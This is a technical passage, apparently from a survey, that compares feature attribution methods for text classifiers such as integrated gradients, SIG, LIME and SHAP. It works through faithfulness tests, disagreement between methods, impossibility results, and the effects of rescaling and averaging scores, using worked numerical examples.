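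The kind of planted rule also affects the test. Leave-one-out, and so SIG, easily finds a single decisive word, because removing it reverses the prediction. If the researchers plant two words and make either of them sufficient, leave-one-out misses both in texts that contain both, because the other word remains when one is removed, while IG can still credit each of them. Including such rules would test SIG more fairly than using a single decisive word, but the results would still apply to a model trained on artificial cues. A model trained on real reviews may combine dozens of weak cues, and a method that finds one strong planted word may still rank these badly.

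## Why no method has been shown to be the most faithful

To count as the most faithful, a method would have to beat competitors with sensible settings on several models and tasks, under tests that don't resemble its own design. The main comparisons on text have different winners. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, found gradient methods best overall. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, found gradient times input best on one test and other methods best on the rest. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) chose integrated gradients.

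| Study | Models | Test | Best method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atanasova and colleagues, 2020 | BERT and two older designs | Average of five properties | Gradient × input (4 of 9 settings) |
| Zaman and Belinkov, 2022 | Multilingual BERT, XLM-R | Matching scores for translations | Gradient × input |
| Zaman and Belinkov, 2022 | Multilingual BERT, XLM-R | Comprehensiveness | IG, by 0.0002 |
| Enguehard, 2023 | BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa | Removing words | SIG |
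| Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024 | Fine-tuned Gemma-2b | Rewriting words fluently | Gradient norm or erasure |
| *Application of integrated gradients*, 2025 | RoBERTa | Removing words | IG |

Most of these results are for BERT and related models, and those from 2020 and 2022 are now mainly of historical interest. Newer tests on GPT-style models are also inconclusive. In *Jacobian Scopes*, for example, IG performs clearly worse than gradient times input on LLaMA models but ties with it on Qwen.

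### The setting that decided the early comparisons

Atanasova and colleagues tested BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN) on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews and of tweets. They did not include IG. Only one of their five properties was faithfulness, which they measured by masking words from the highest score down and tracking the fall in the model's performance. The others were agreement with human annotators, how well the scores predict the model's confidence, and whether similar models and similar texts get similar scores. They scaled each property to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the five:

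| Method | BERT: inference | BERT: film reviews | BERT: tweets | LSTM: film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 | 0.233 |
| Gradient × input, norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 | 0.685 |
| Plain gradient, norm | 0.781 | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.583 |
| Occlusion (one token set to zero) | 0.523 | 0.323 | 0.556 | 0.589 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 | 0.481 |
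| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 | 0.343 |

LIME is the best method for BERT on natural language inference but does worse than random for the LSTM on film reviews. Random attribution scores reach 0.517 for BERT on film reviews, well above occlusion, so a middling average is not evidence that a method works.

The largest differences come from how the scores within each token's embedding are combined. Atanasova and colleagues combined them by taking either their mean or their Euclidean norm. The mean ranks tokens exactly as the signed sum does, because it is that sum divided by a constant. Switching from the mean to the norm raises the result for gradient times input from 0.364 to 0.796 on inference, which is more than the gap between any two of the leading methods. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between words.

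Zaman and Belinkov found the same pattern with a test that avoids broken sentences. They trained multilingual models on English inference data and ran them on English sentences and on Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations. Software matched the words of each translation to the English words, and they added up the scores of all the foreign words matched to each English one. For example, "8pm" gets the combined score of "20" and "Uhr" from the German text. The result is the rank correlation between the English scores and the transferred ones, where higher is better. With the top predicted class as the target, they found:

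| Method | Translation test | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Agreement with annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient × input, norm | 0.720 | 0.315 | 0.248 | 0.651 |
| Layer activation, norm | 0.697 | 0.311 | 0.321 | 0.437 |
| IG, norm | 0.610 | 0.310 | 0.267 | 0.633 |
| Plain gradient, norm | 0.566 | 0.316 | 0.264 | 0.653 |
| IG, mean | 0.188 | 0.304 | 0.286 | 0.473 |
| Occlusion | 0.148 | 0.290 | 0.289 | 0.547 |
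| Gradient × input, mean | 0.059 | 0.295 | 0.281 | 0.395 |
| LIME | 0.042 | 0.297 | 0.289 | 0.407 |

IG became the best-scoring method on comprehensiveness (0.316, with the norm) and sufficiency (0.231, with the mean, where lower is better) when the attribution target was instead the model's loss on the correct label. Changing the target alone therefore changed which method scored best.

Zaman and Belinkov conclude that deletion tests can't distinguish the methods, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores barely vary between them while translation test scores vary widely. But a test can give methods very different scores without measuring their faithfulness. Layer activation ranks second on the translation test, even though it only measures how strongly the neurons in one layer respond. It doesn't use the prediction, so its scores are the same whichever output the user wants to explain.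 A method that always gave "not" and its translations a high score would also do well, whether or not "not" affected the prediction.

The results of the translation test also depend on the model. Correlations averaged over all methods were 0.36 to 0.41 for the four main languages but only 0.14 for Thai, where the model was less accurate. If a model processes a Thai sentence differently from its English version, faithful scores for the two sentences should also differ.

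The number of methods compared is also a little misleading. Guided backpropagation, which alters the gradients of ReLUs, got exactly the same results as the plain gradient whenever both used the norm, probably because BERT-type models use a different activation function and so leave the method almost nothing to alter.

### IG against SIG in 2025

The 2025 study compared IG, SIG, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP on BERTAgent, a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. It used about 4,700 texts from four sources: tweets about COVID-19, sentences from film reviews, sentences from stories about verbal aggression, and very short tweets. It did not test DIG, because of the computation required and because DIG had not consistently improved on IG with RoBERTa in 2021.

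DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP had the worst comprehensiveness and sufficiency on all four datasets. SIG beat IG only on comprehensiveness for the very short tweets, and in an analysis by length, it had the same advantage only for texts of up to ten tokens. SIG took 4.66 seconds per short tweet, compared with 0.45 for IG, so the study used IG.

The comparison was not quite equal. IG always ran with 300 steps, while SIG ran with 300 only on the short tweets and 50 on the other datasets, so SIG won only where it had as many steps as IG. The number of steps probably doesn't explain this, though, since IG's results hardly changed between 50 and 1,000 steps. SIG's longer running time is a weaker argument against it than it seems, because software can compute exact SIG scores as leave-one-out scores, without gradients.

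More surprisingly, results on the choice of baseline conflict. Enguehard found that replacing padding with the mask token doubled IG's comprehensiveness on average, across models that included RoBERTa. In the 2025 study, the mask was consistently the worst of four baselines for IG, while zero, padding and the average embedding performed about equally well. That study's model, BERTAgent, has the same architecture as RoBERTa but outputs a rating instead of class probabilities. The study also ranked words by the absolute size of their scores and measured the absolute change in the rating, so words that lowered the rating counted as much as words that raised it. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. Advice on baselines evidently doesn't carry over from one model and test to another, even within one model family.

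Three psychologists then judged IG's highlights on 178 texts. They rated most of them highly, but found passages wrongly marked as agentic in about 20 percent of the texts. Their judgments measured the plausibility of the highlights, which were based on processed scores. The researchers had set to zero any scores that opposed the overall rating, and merged words such as "not" with the words they modify.

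Changing only the metric can also change the ranking. Sarpong and Commey describe earlier work in which the method ranked highest by one popular faithfulness metric often came last on another.

### How much the methods disagree

Before measuring disagreement between methods, Krishna and colleagues asked their 25 data scientists what they would count as a disagreement. Twenty-four said that the sizes of scores from different methods aren't comparable, so they look at which words rank highest, in what order and with which sign. The researchers turned these answers into six measures of disagreement.

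Suppose IG's top three words for a review are "superb", "acting" and "thin", while LIME's are "superb", "thin" and "but". Feature agreement is the share of top words that appear in both lists, here 2/3. Rank agreement also requires the same position, which only "superb" has, so it is 1/3. Sign agreement requires the same sign rather than the same position, so it is also 1/3 if "thin" is negative for IG and positive for LIME. Signed rank agreement requires the same sign and the same position. The last two measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare the order of a chosen set of words.

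On news sentences, rank agreement is under 10 percent for most pairs of methods, but two random rankings of an average sentence, which has about 44 words, would agree on only about 2 percent of positions. Plain gradients and gradient times input share 61 percent of the words in their lists of eleven, compared with about 25 percent for two random lists. The methods clearly agree more than chance would predict, but not enough for a user to treat them as interchangeable.

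Disagreement also varies with the data. On news text, LIME's rank correlation with other methods was 0.4 to 0.6. The correlation was 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates the scores from a sample of altered texts. On images divided into a few large regions, the correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP rose to 0.90, while IG and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of almost exactly zero. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features and the complexity of the model.

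When practitioners had to choose between conflicting explanations, they picked KernelSHAP in 66.7 percent of the conflicts that involved it and gradient times input in 7.0 percent of those that involved it. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition. Neither kind of reason is evidence that the scores were faithful in that case.

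The 86 percent who had no principled way to resolve conflicts were 12 of only 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of the 12 used personal rules and five did not know what to do. The other two participants tried to measure which explanation fitted the model better.

### Top words and phrases

How much two methods agree depends on how many of their top-ranked words are compared. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, for example, uses only the top one or two words. This is enough to check whether a method finds a planted word, but it doesn't test the order of the remaining words.

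*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) proposed a flexible cut-off. A word counts as important if its score is higher than those of both neighbours and above the average for the text. If six words have the scores 0.1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, which average 0.3, the second and fifth are selected. The third has a higher score than the fifth but is left out because the second word, next to it, scores higher.

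One study applied six methods to DistilBERT on a dataset of sentence pairs for natural language inference. Its measure of agreement between two methods is the average score of the words that at least one of them selects, where a word scores 1 if both select it and ½ if only one does. A result of 0.5 therefore means no overlap. With fixed cut-offs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed most, and pairs that included gradient times input or IG agreed least.

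The flexible cut-off raised agreement only slightly. The largest gains were 0.10 for gradient times input and 0.04 for IG, both against very short fixed lists, and there was no gain against fixed lists of more than five words. The table lists the gains as sums over pairs of methods, so the gain for a single pair may be smaller. The cut-off also selects an average of 7.3 words for IG, while human annotators marked about 4, and longer lists overlap more by chance.

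A follow-up paper, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024), tested whether methods pick different words from the same phrase and found that they often do. In 1,963 determiner-noun phrases, such as "the ships", the plain gradient selected the noun 1,951 times. In 899 of those cases, gradient times input selected the determiner. Gradient times input and IG also filled about a tenth of their top four places with punctuation, although a full stop is an unlikely cue because nearly every sentence in the data ends in one.

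When the researchers compared phrases instead of words, average agreement rose from 0.61 to 0.69. Two methods shared about 22 percent of the words that either selected, and 38 percent of the phrases. But chance agreement also rose, from about 0.58 for words to 0.66 for phrases. The researchers estimated it by shuffling each method's scores, comparing the result with the original, and averaging over the six methods. Agreement exceeded chance by roughly 0.03 in both cases, so comparing phrases doesn't show that the methods agree much more than word lists suggest.

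The study lists two versions of IG, with and without multiplication by the input. One version's agreement with other methods on words was 0.58 to 0.59, slightly below the 0.60 for its shuffled scores. This version appears to be the averaged gradient alone, without the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ from IG's definition. The multiplied version scored 0.58 to 0.64, against 0.58 for its shuffled scores. With a stricter cut-off that ignores negative scores when computing the average, all methods beat chance.

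Kamp and colleagues suggest using agreement between attribution methods as a rough sign of faithfulness, because a finding confirmed by different means is more likely to be right. They add that this works only if the methods aren't similar by design. Even different methods can fail in the same way, as gradient times input and leave-one-out do when either of two words alone is enough to produce the prediction.

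### Different questions and numerical errors

Two methods can disagree because they answer different questions, or because they answer the same question and at least one is inaccurate. Only in the second case must one of them be wrong. Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy helps to separate the two causes by describing attribution methods through five choices:

| Choice | Question it settles | Example for text |
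| --- | --- | --- |
| Value function | What does it mean for a word to be absent? | Deleting the word or masking it |
| Reference | What is the text compared with? | IG's zero or mask baseline |
| Path | Which intermediate inputs count? | IG's straight line, DIG's bent path |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered texts count as nearby? | LIME's random deletions |
| Conservation rule | What passes back through the layers? | DeepLIFT's activation differences |

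For text, researchers must also choose which output number to explain and how to combine the scores within an embedding. The early comparisons show how much the second choice matters.

To find the cause of a conflict between two methods, one can list these choices for both, make them equal where possible and run the methods again. If the conflict disappears, the methods were measuring different quantities. If it remains, one can check for numerical error by using more steps or samples, repeating any random sampling, or comparing the scores with an exact formula.

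The "not good" model has examples of both causes. IG gives "not" −1 and leave-one-out gives it −2. Both values are exact. They differ because IG adds both words gradually and leave-one-out removes one, so using more steps would not remove the difference. IG with ten steps gives "not" −1.1, which is an inaccurate estimate of −1. Any difference between SIG and leave-one-out with the same mask token would also be an estimation error.

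Numerical error is probably the smaller cause in Krishna and colleagues' experiments. They increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing noticeably, and used 500 steps for IG on text. Numerical error is a more serious possibility in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's tests, where IG ran with five steps. This procedure won't resolve some conflicts because the methods have too little in common. For instance, DeepLIFT has no set of altered texts to match with LIME's.

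Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the only correct one. This is fair to the methods, since different baselines suit different questions. But it is not enough for users, because a clearly stated baseline can still be a poor choice for what they want to know. Once a user has chosen a question, scores can also be right or wrong. For example, someone who wants to know the effect of masking one word can run the model with and without the mask, and any score that differs from the change in output is wrong for that purpose.

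### One set of scores can't fit every change to a text

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) treat attribution methods as ways of fitting a simple function to a complicated model around one input. They use this to prove that no method fits best for every choice of nearby inputs, a result they call a "no free lunch" theorem.

The "not good" model is small enough to show why. Treat the scores as a prediction rule, in which the output for a text is a starting value plus the scores of the words that are present. The model's true outputs are 0 for the empty text, 1 for "good", 0 for "not" and −1 for "not good". The best scores depend on which of these texts the rule has to match:

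| Texts to match | Starting value | "not" | "good" | Result on the four texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "not good", "not" and "good" | 2 | −2 | −1 | Predicts 2 for the empty text; the output is 0 |
| Empty text, "not" and "good" | 0 | 0 | 1 | Predicts 1 for "not good"; the output is −1 |
| All four | ½ | −1 | 0 | Off by ½ on every text |

The first row gives the leave-one-out scores, and the last row gives the IG scores. Each row has the best scores for its own set of texts. The first two rows are exact on their own sets but fail badly on the text those sets leave out.

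No choice of scores avoids this. Under any rule of this kind, the predictions for the empty text and "not good" add up to the same number as the predictions for "not" and "good". The model's actual outputs for these two pairs add up to −1 and 1, a difference of 2. The absolute errors of the four predictions must therefore total at least 2, so at least one is ½ or more.

The general argument has three steps:

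1. If the model is not additive, even the best additive rule has some error, d, on its worst text. In the example, d is ½.
2. Any other scores must have an error of at least d on some text, since otherwise they would be better than the best.
3. A user who cares about exactly that text will find an error of at least d, however well the scores fit the texts for which the method was designed.

The result assumes that people use the scores to make additive predictions, and that the set of relevant texts can change after the method is chosen. If the texts and the error measure are fixed in advance, there may still be a best method. One method can also still be worse than another on every text that anyone cares about. The result doesn't apply to richer explanations, such as one that adds a score for the *pair* "not" and "good", which would fit all four texts exactly.

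### What a score can't reveal about the model

Users often take a positive score to mean that increasing a feature would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that inferences of this kind can be no better than random guessing when the method satisfies completeness and linearity, as IG and SHAP do, and the models in question can be complicated enough.

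A single input is enough to see the idea. Let x be the strength of the praise in a review, with a baseline of 0 and a real value of 1, and consider two models:

F(x) = x

G(x) = 3x − 2x²

F and G both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real value. Because x is the only input, completeness requires its score to equal the whole change in output, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 in both models. But the slope at x = 1 is 1 for F and −1 for G, so slightly stronger praise raises F's output and lowers G's.

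Suppose someone has to guess the direction from the score alone, and whenever the score is 1 they answer "it rises" with probability p. They are right with probability p if the model is F and with probability 1 − p if it is G. These add up to 1 whatever p is, as they would for a coin toss, so being right more often about F means being wrong more often about G.

The same construction works for many inputs. If the output is a sum of functions, one for each input, linearity allows each function to be scored separately. In IG and SHAP, an input that a function doesn't use scores zero, so each function affects only its own input's score. Completeness makes that score equal to the change in the function between the baseline and the input's real value. The function can therefore behave in any way near the real value without changing the score.

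The argument holds only if the set of possible models includes both F and G. Neural networks are flexible enough to represent both. If all the models were linear, a score of 1 would determine the direction.

It also applies only to certain questions. The score of 1 is correct as a measure of how much the output changed between the baseline and the text. The plain gradient, which does not satisfy completeness, directly shows how the output responds to slightly stronger praise, with 1 for F and −1 for G. Anyone who can run the model can also try a stronger review and look at the output.

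The theorem covers the worst case. Trained models may behave more regularly than that, so that a positive score usually does mean that more praise raises the output. Experiments can test whether this holds for a particular kind of model.

Sarpong and Commey cite Bilodeau and colleagues as proof that disagreement between methods is mathematically unavoidable. The example with F and G points to a different problem, because all complete methods agree on a score of 1 for both models, yet the user can't tell from that score which way the output would move.

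## How scores from several methods are averaged, and why

Someone who has no good reason to trust one attribution method over the others can run several and average their scores for each word. The average makes sense only if the scores are comparable, and most of the work is in making them comparable.

### The procedure

For one text and one model, the steps are as follows.

1. Choose one output number and explain it with every method. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), for example, uses IG to find out which words make a model classify a prompt as a test. Its target is the logit for "Evaluation" minus the logit for "Deployment". Anyone who wanted to average those scores with leave-one-out scores would have to measure how removing a word changes the same difference.
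2. Use the same baseline for every method that needs one. Bau Lab's course notes, which list even unrelated random text as a candidate, warn that the choice can change the scores dramatically.
3. Convert all scores to the same words. For IG and DIG, this means adding up the scores of a word's pieces. For SIG, it means masking all the pieces together.
4. Decide whether to keep the signs.
5. Rescale each method's scores.
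6. Take the mean for each word.

The methods being averaged must either all keep the signs of their scores or all drop them. In the evaluation-awareness study, positive scores mark words that push the model towards "Evaluation" and negative scores mark words that push it towards "Deployment", so dropping the signs would merge two opposite groups. Zaman and Belinkov sometimes used norms, which are never negative and so shouldn't be averaged with signed scores from another method. For a word that lowers the output, a norm of 0.4 from one method and a signed score of −0.4 from another would average to zero.

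### Rescaling rules

Without rescaling, a method whose scores run from −50 to 50 would drown out one whose scores run from −1 to 1. Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024), in *NormEnsembleXAI*, compared three rules for preventing this. For a score s from one method, they are:

Standardisation: (s − mean) / standard deviation

Robust standardisation: (s − median) / interquartile range

Second-moment scaling: s / standard deviation

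The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the scores, so a few extreme scores hardly affect it. Two other common rules are min–max rescaling, which sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, and dividing by the Euclidean length of the list of scores, as SIG may do. Here is what each rule does to some made-up scores for a five-word review:

| Rule | "superb" | "acting" | "but" | "thin" | "plot" |
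| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| Standardisation | 1.80 | 0 | −0.26 | −1.28 | −0.26 |
| Robust standardisation | 8.00 | 1.00 | 0 | −4.00 | 0 |
| Second-moment scaling | 2.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 | −0.77 | 0.26 |
| Min–max | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Unit length | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.31 | 0.10 |

"Plot" raised the output slightly, but standardisation gives it a negative score because 0.10 is below the average. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues warn that both rules that subtract something can change signs in this way. Min–max gives "thin" a zero, as if the word had no effect, although it is the only word that counted against the prediction. Robust standardisation inflates "superb" to 8 because most of the other scores lie close together. This is probably common in text, where many words score near zero.

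Dividing scores by their sum makes them add up to one, but this works only if no score is negative. IG's scores for "not good" are −1 for "not" and 0 for "good". Their sum is −1, so dividing by it would change the score for "not" from −1 to 1.

Whether the divisor comes from one text or from many also matters. When either "superb" or "wonderful" is enough to support a prediction, the exact SIG scores for both are zero, and a list of zeros can't be rescaled to unit length because its length is zero. If numerical error made the computed scores 0.001 and −0.002, rescaling to unit length would turn them into 0.45 and −0.89. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues compute each method's mean and standard deviation over all inputs in a dataset, and dividing by that standard deviation would leave such scores close to zero.

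They tested the rules by averaging twelve methods, including IG, LIME and KernelSHAP, on an image classifier. The faithfulness test removes pixels in order of their scores. The class test checks whether the scores change, as they should, when the methods explain a different, randomly chosen class. Stability measures how much the scores change when the image changes slightly, and the location test checks whether the top-scored pixel lies on the object.

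| Rescaling before taking the mean | Faithfulness (lower is better) | Class test (lower is better) | Stability (lower is better) | Location (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standardisation | 0.023 | 0.107 | 0.325 | 0.790 |
| Robust standardisation | 0.061 | 0.344 | 1.064 | 0.700 |
| Second-moment scaling | 0.023 | 0.167 | 0.314 | 0.790 |
| Single methods, on average | 0.051 | 0.367 | 0.549 | 0.720 |

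With robust standardisation, the mean did worse than the average single method on three of the four tests. A poor rescaling rule can therefore cancel the benefit of averaging.

Standardisation and second-moment scaling did equally well on two tests. This is because standardisation subtracts a fixed number from all of a method's scores, which shifts every pixel's mean by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. The two rules otherwise differ only in how they handle the colour channels, so tests that use only the ranking should give nearly the same result for both. Second-moment scaling is safer for text because it also preserves the signs of the scores.

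### When the average still adds up

IG and DIG both satisfy completeness. If they use the same baseline, each list of scores adds up to F(x) − F(x′), and so does the mean of the two lists. Rescaling is then unnecessary because the scores are already in the same units.

The "not good" model can illustrate this. It has no vocabulary from which to build a real DIG path, so a path that adds "good" first and then "not" will stand in for one. This path is an extreme detour, but it keeps the numbers simple.

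| Scores averaged | "not" | "good" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG alone | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| DIG alone | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| IG and DIG, raw | −1.50 | 0.50 | −1 |
| IG and DIG, unit length | −0.95 | 0.22 | −0.72 |
| IG, DIG and SIG, raw | −1.67 | 0 | −1.67 |

The output changes by −1 between the empty text and "not good", and the raw mean scores of IG and DIG add up to that change. After rescaling they no longer do, because the two lists are divided by different numbers. Adding SIG to the mean breaks the match even without rescaling, because SIG's raw scores of −2 and −1 add up to −3.

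Multiplying the finished averages by a suitable factor would make them add up to −1 again. This would not restore the total's original meaning, because almost any list of numbers, even a random one, can be rescaled to add up to −1.

One weakness of the raw mean is that methods with larger scores influence it more, so DIG counts for more than IG in this example. The mean also carries over numerical errors. With too few steps, each method's total differs from the true change, and the error in the mean's total is the average of the methods' errors. If IG and DIG use different baselines, their mean adds up to F(x) minus the average of the two baseline outputs, which is harder to interpret.

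### The case for averaging

The usual reason for averaging is that methods disagree and nobody knows which is right. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, turned this into a mathematical argument. Suppose an input has a true attribution t, and J methods produce the attributions e₁, …, e_J, with mean ē. Then

‖ē − t‖² = (1/J) × Σⱼ ‖eⱼ − t‖² − (1/J) × Σⱼ ‖eⱼ − ē‖²

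The squared error of the mean score equals the average squared error of the methods minus the spread of their scores around the mean. The spread is never negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the methods' average squared error, and it is smaller unless all the methods give identical scores.

To prove this, we write each method's error as (eⱼ − ē) + (ē − t) and square it, which gives the two squared terms plus twice the product of the two parts. The product averages to zero over the methods because the deviations eⱼ − ē add up to zero.

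The formula applies to a single word as well. Let the true score be 0.5:

| Scores from three methods | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the mean | Squared error of the best method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.047 | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0 | 0.010 |

Suppose the true score is 0.5 and error is measured as the squared difference from it. If three methods give 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, their errors lie on both sides of the truth and partly cancel, so the mean of 0.6 is as accurate as the best method. If they give 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, all three are too high and so is their mean. The mean's squared error is then slightly lower than the methods' average squared error, but four times that of the best method. Of these three examples, the mean beats every method only when the scores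 are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, because their errors cancel exactly.

The guarantee therefore helps a user who would otherwise pick a method at random, but not one who could have picked the best. Nor does it mean that adding methods helps. Suppose the true score is 0.5 and two methods give 0.4 and 0.6, so their mean is exactly right. If a third method gives 2.0, the mean rises to 1.0 and its squared error rises from 0 to 0.25. That is still far below the average squared error of the three methods, but only because the third method's error is so large.

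Including a bad method in the average is a realistic concern for text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* found that some of the most popular method configurations did poorly even when a simple planted word decided the class, while a method that critics had judged too simplistic worked remarkably well for BERT. Averaging that method's scores with those of the poor ones could easily have given worse results than using it alone.

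### Errors that IG, DIG and SIG share

How much averaging helps depends on how similar the methods' errors are. Suppose J methods have errors that are zero on average and equally large, with a squared size of σ², and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The expected squared error of their mean is then

σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

If three methods have unrelated errors, each with variance σ², the error variance of their average is a third of σ². If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, it is 87 percent of σ², so running three methods gains very little over running one. Averaging does not reduce any error that is the same in all three.

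IG, DIG and SIG all add up gradients along a path from a baseline, so a poor baseline can distort more than one of them in the same direction. For example, if all three use the mask token as the baseline, BERT may guess a masked word from its neighbours, which lowers SIG's score for that word and may affect the other two. But exact SIG scores don't depend on gradients between real words, so SIG probably adds more variety to an average than DIG does. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly the three methods' errors correlate, which would require texts with known true scores.

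Equal weights also favor an approach that several of the methods share. Exact SIG scores are the same as leave-one-out scores when both use the same mask token, so an average of IG, SIG and leave-one-out counts leave-one-out twice. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues' twelve methods include three that estimate versions of the Shapley value, so their average counts that approach three times.

### Results on images

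Rieger and Hansen tested their argument on five networks that classify photographs. They averaged plain gradients, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, IG and Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map of the important regions from a network's convolutional layers. They dropped negative scores and scaled each method's map to sum to one. Their test replaces image segments with uninformative filler, starting with the highest-scored, and gives a higher result the sooner the network's output falls.

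| Network | IG | Average of the five methods | Best single method | Mean map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception | 76.0 | 76.5 | 78.7 (Grad-CAM) | 79.9 |
| ResNet101 | 76.0 | 76.9 | 77.8 (Grad-CAM) | 81.1 |
| ResNet50 | 76.2 | 77.9 | 80.9 (guided backpropagation) | 80.9 |
| VGG19 | 79.8 | 83.1 | 86.1 (Grad-CAM) | 86.6 |
| Xception | 73.3 | 73.8 | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) | 76.7 |

The mean map beat the best single method on four networks and tied with it on ResNet50, although Rieger and Hansen write that it won on all five. This is better than the formula guarantees. The best single method also changed from network to network, so a user who used any one method throughout would have got worse results than the mean map on at least four networks.

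Averaging helped less on smaller images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the mean only matched the best methods, but on pictures of clothing it beat every method. Rieger and Hansen suggest that simple tasks leave less uncertainty for averaging to remove.

Rieger and Hansen also compared the maps with regions that people had marked as important in 90 photographs. The mean of all five methods had a similarity of 0.63 to 0.66 with these regions, depending on the network. Averaging only SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the two methods that agreed best with people, raised this to 0.65 to 0.70. But Rieger and Hansen identified the two best methods with the same photographs on which they tested the pair, and agreement with people is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

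Another reason to average is to make attributions harder to manipulate. An attacker can change an image imperceptibly so that the prediction stays the same but the attribution resembles that of a different image. When Rieger and Hansen ran this attack on 100 photographs, the correlation with the attacker's target attribution rose by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods, including IG, and by 0.54 for a mean of three. The attacker knew which methods were in the mean. Attacks on one method also transferred poorly to others, which helps a defender who keeps the choice of method secret.

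ExplainFooler can disturb the scores of IG and LIME on text by changing a few words, so an average might help there too. But swapping words is a different kind of attack from slightly adjusting pixels, so the image results don't show how well an average would resist it.

Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues' results are less favourable to averaging. In every category of test, at least one of their twelve single methods beat the averages, though the lead was clear only in the category measuring how few pixels carried most of the score. The best method differed between categories, and they see the main benefit of averaging as acceptable performance in all of them. They leave text to future work.

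### "Not good", averaged

For "not good", with each method's scores rescaled to unit length, the results are:

| Method | "not" | "good" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IG | −1 | 0 |
| DIG ("good" first) | −0.89 | 0.45 |
| SIG | −0.89 | −0.45 |
| Mean | −0.93 | 0 |

According to all three methods, "not" strongly lowered the output. The word "good" had no effect according to IG, raised the output according to DIG and lowered it according to SIG, and its mean score is zero. A reader who saw only the last row would conclude that "good" didn't matter, even though two of the three methods give it half as much weight as "not".

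Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues warn more generally that scores of equal size and opposite sign cancel, which loses information. Taking absolute values before averaging would give 0.93 for "not" and 0.30 for "good". These scores would show that "good" had some influence, but not whether either word's influence was positive or negative.

It is better to report the spread next to the mean. In the table, the average squared distance from the mean is 0.002 for "not" and 0.133 for "good", so about 98 percent of the disagreement is over "good". Computing the spread takes no extra runs of the model, and it shows which words to examine further, for example by running the model on "good" and "not" separately.

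The example also shows a limit of Rieger and Hansen's argument, since they assume that all the methods estimate one true attribution. Averaging reduces errors in that case, but the three lists of raw scores here are exact measurements of different quantities. If the user wants to know the effect of masking each word, SIG's −2 and −1 are correct, and averaging them with the IG and DIG scores produces −1.67 and 0, which is worse.

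### Does averaging produce a real ranking?

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, criticise averaging after using it in a system that predicts loan defaults from 17 inputs, such as income and loan grade. The system applies min–max scaling to SHAP and LIME scores, averages them and passes the top four factors to a language model, which writes an explanation. They expected agreement between the two methods to filter out the quirks of each.

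SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs but only one of their top three. SHAP ranked LIME's top input, owning a home outright, eleventh. On the eight shared inputs, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.43, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Pratama and Tseng conclude that averaging two conflicting rankings yields a third that is an artefact of the rescaling and "not the consensus of anything". They would rather combine the methods' sets of top inputs, since the methods largely agree on those.

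A small example with made-up scores supports them:

| | "superb" | "moving" | "acting" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Method B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Mean after min–max rescaling | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mean after scaling to a sum of one | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

The last two rows use the same model, but "superb" ranks first under min–max scaling and "moving" ranks first under the sum-to-one rule. Min–max scaling stretches Method A's small differences over the full 0-to-1 range, so its slight preference for "superb" has a large effect on the average. The sum-to-one rule keeps those differences small, so Method B's stronger preference for "moving" decides the ranking.

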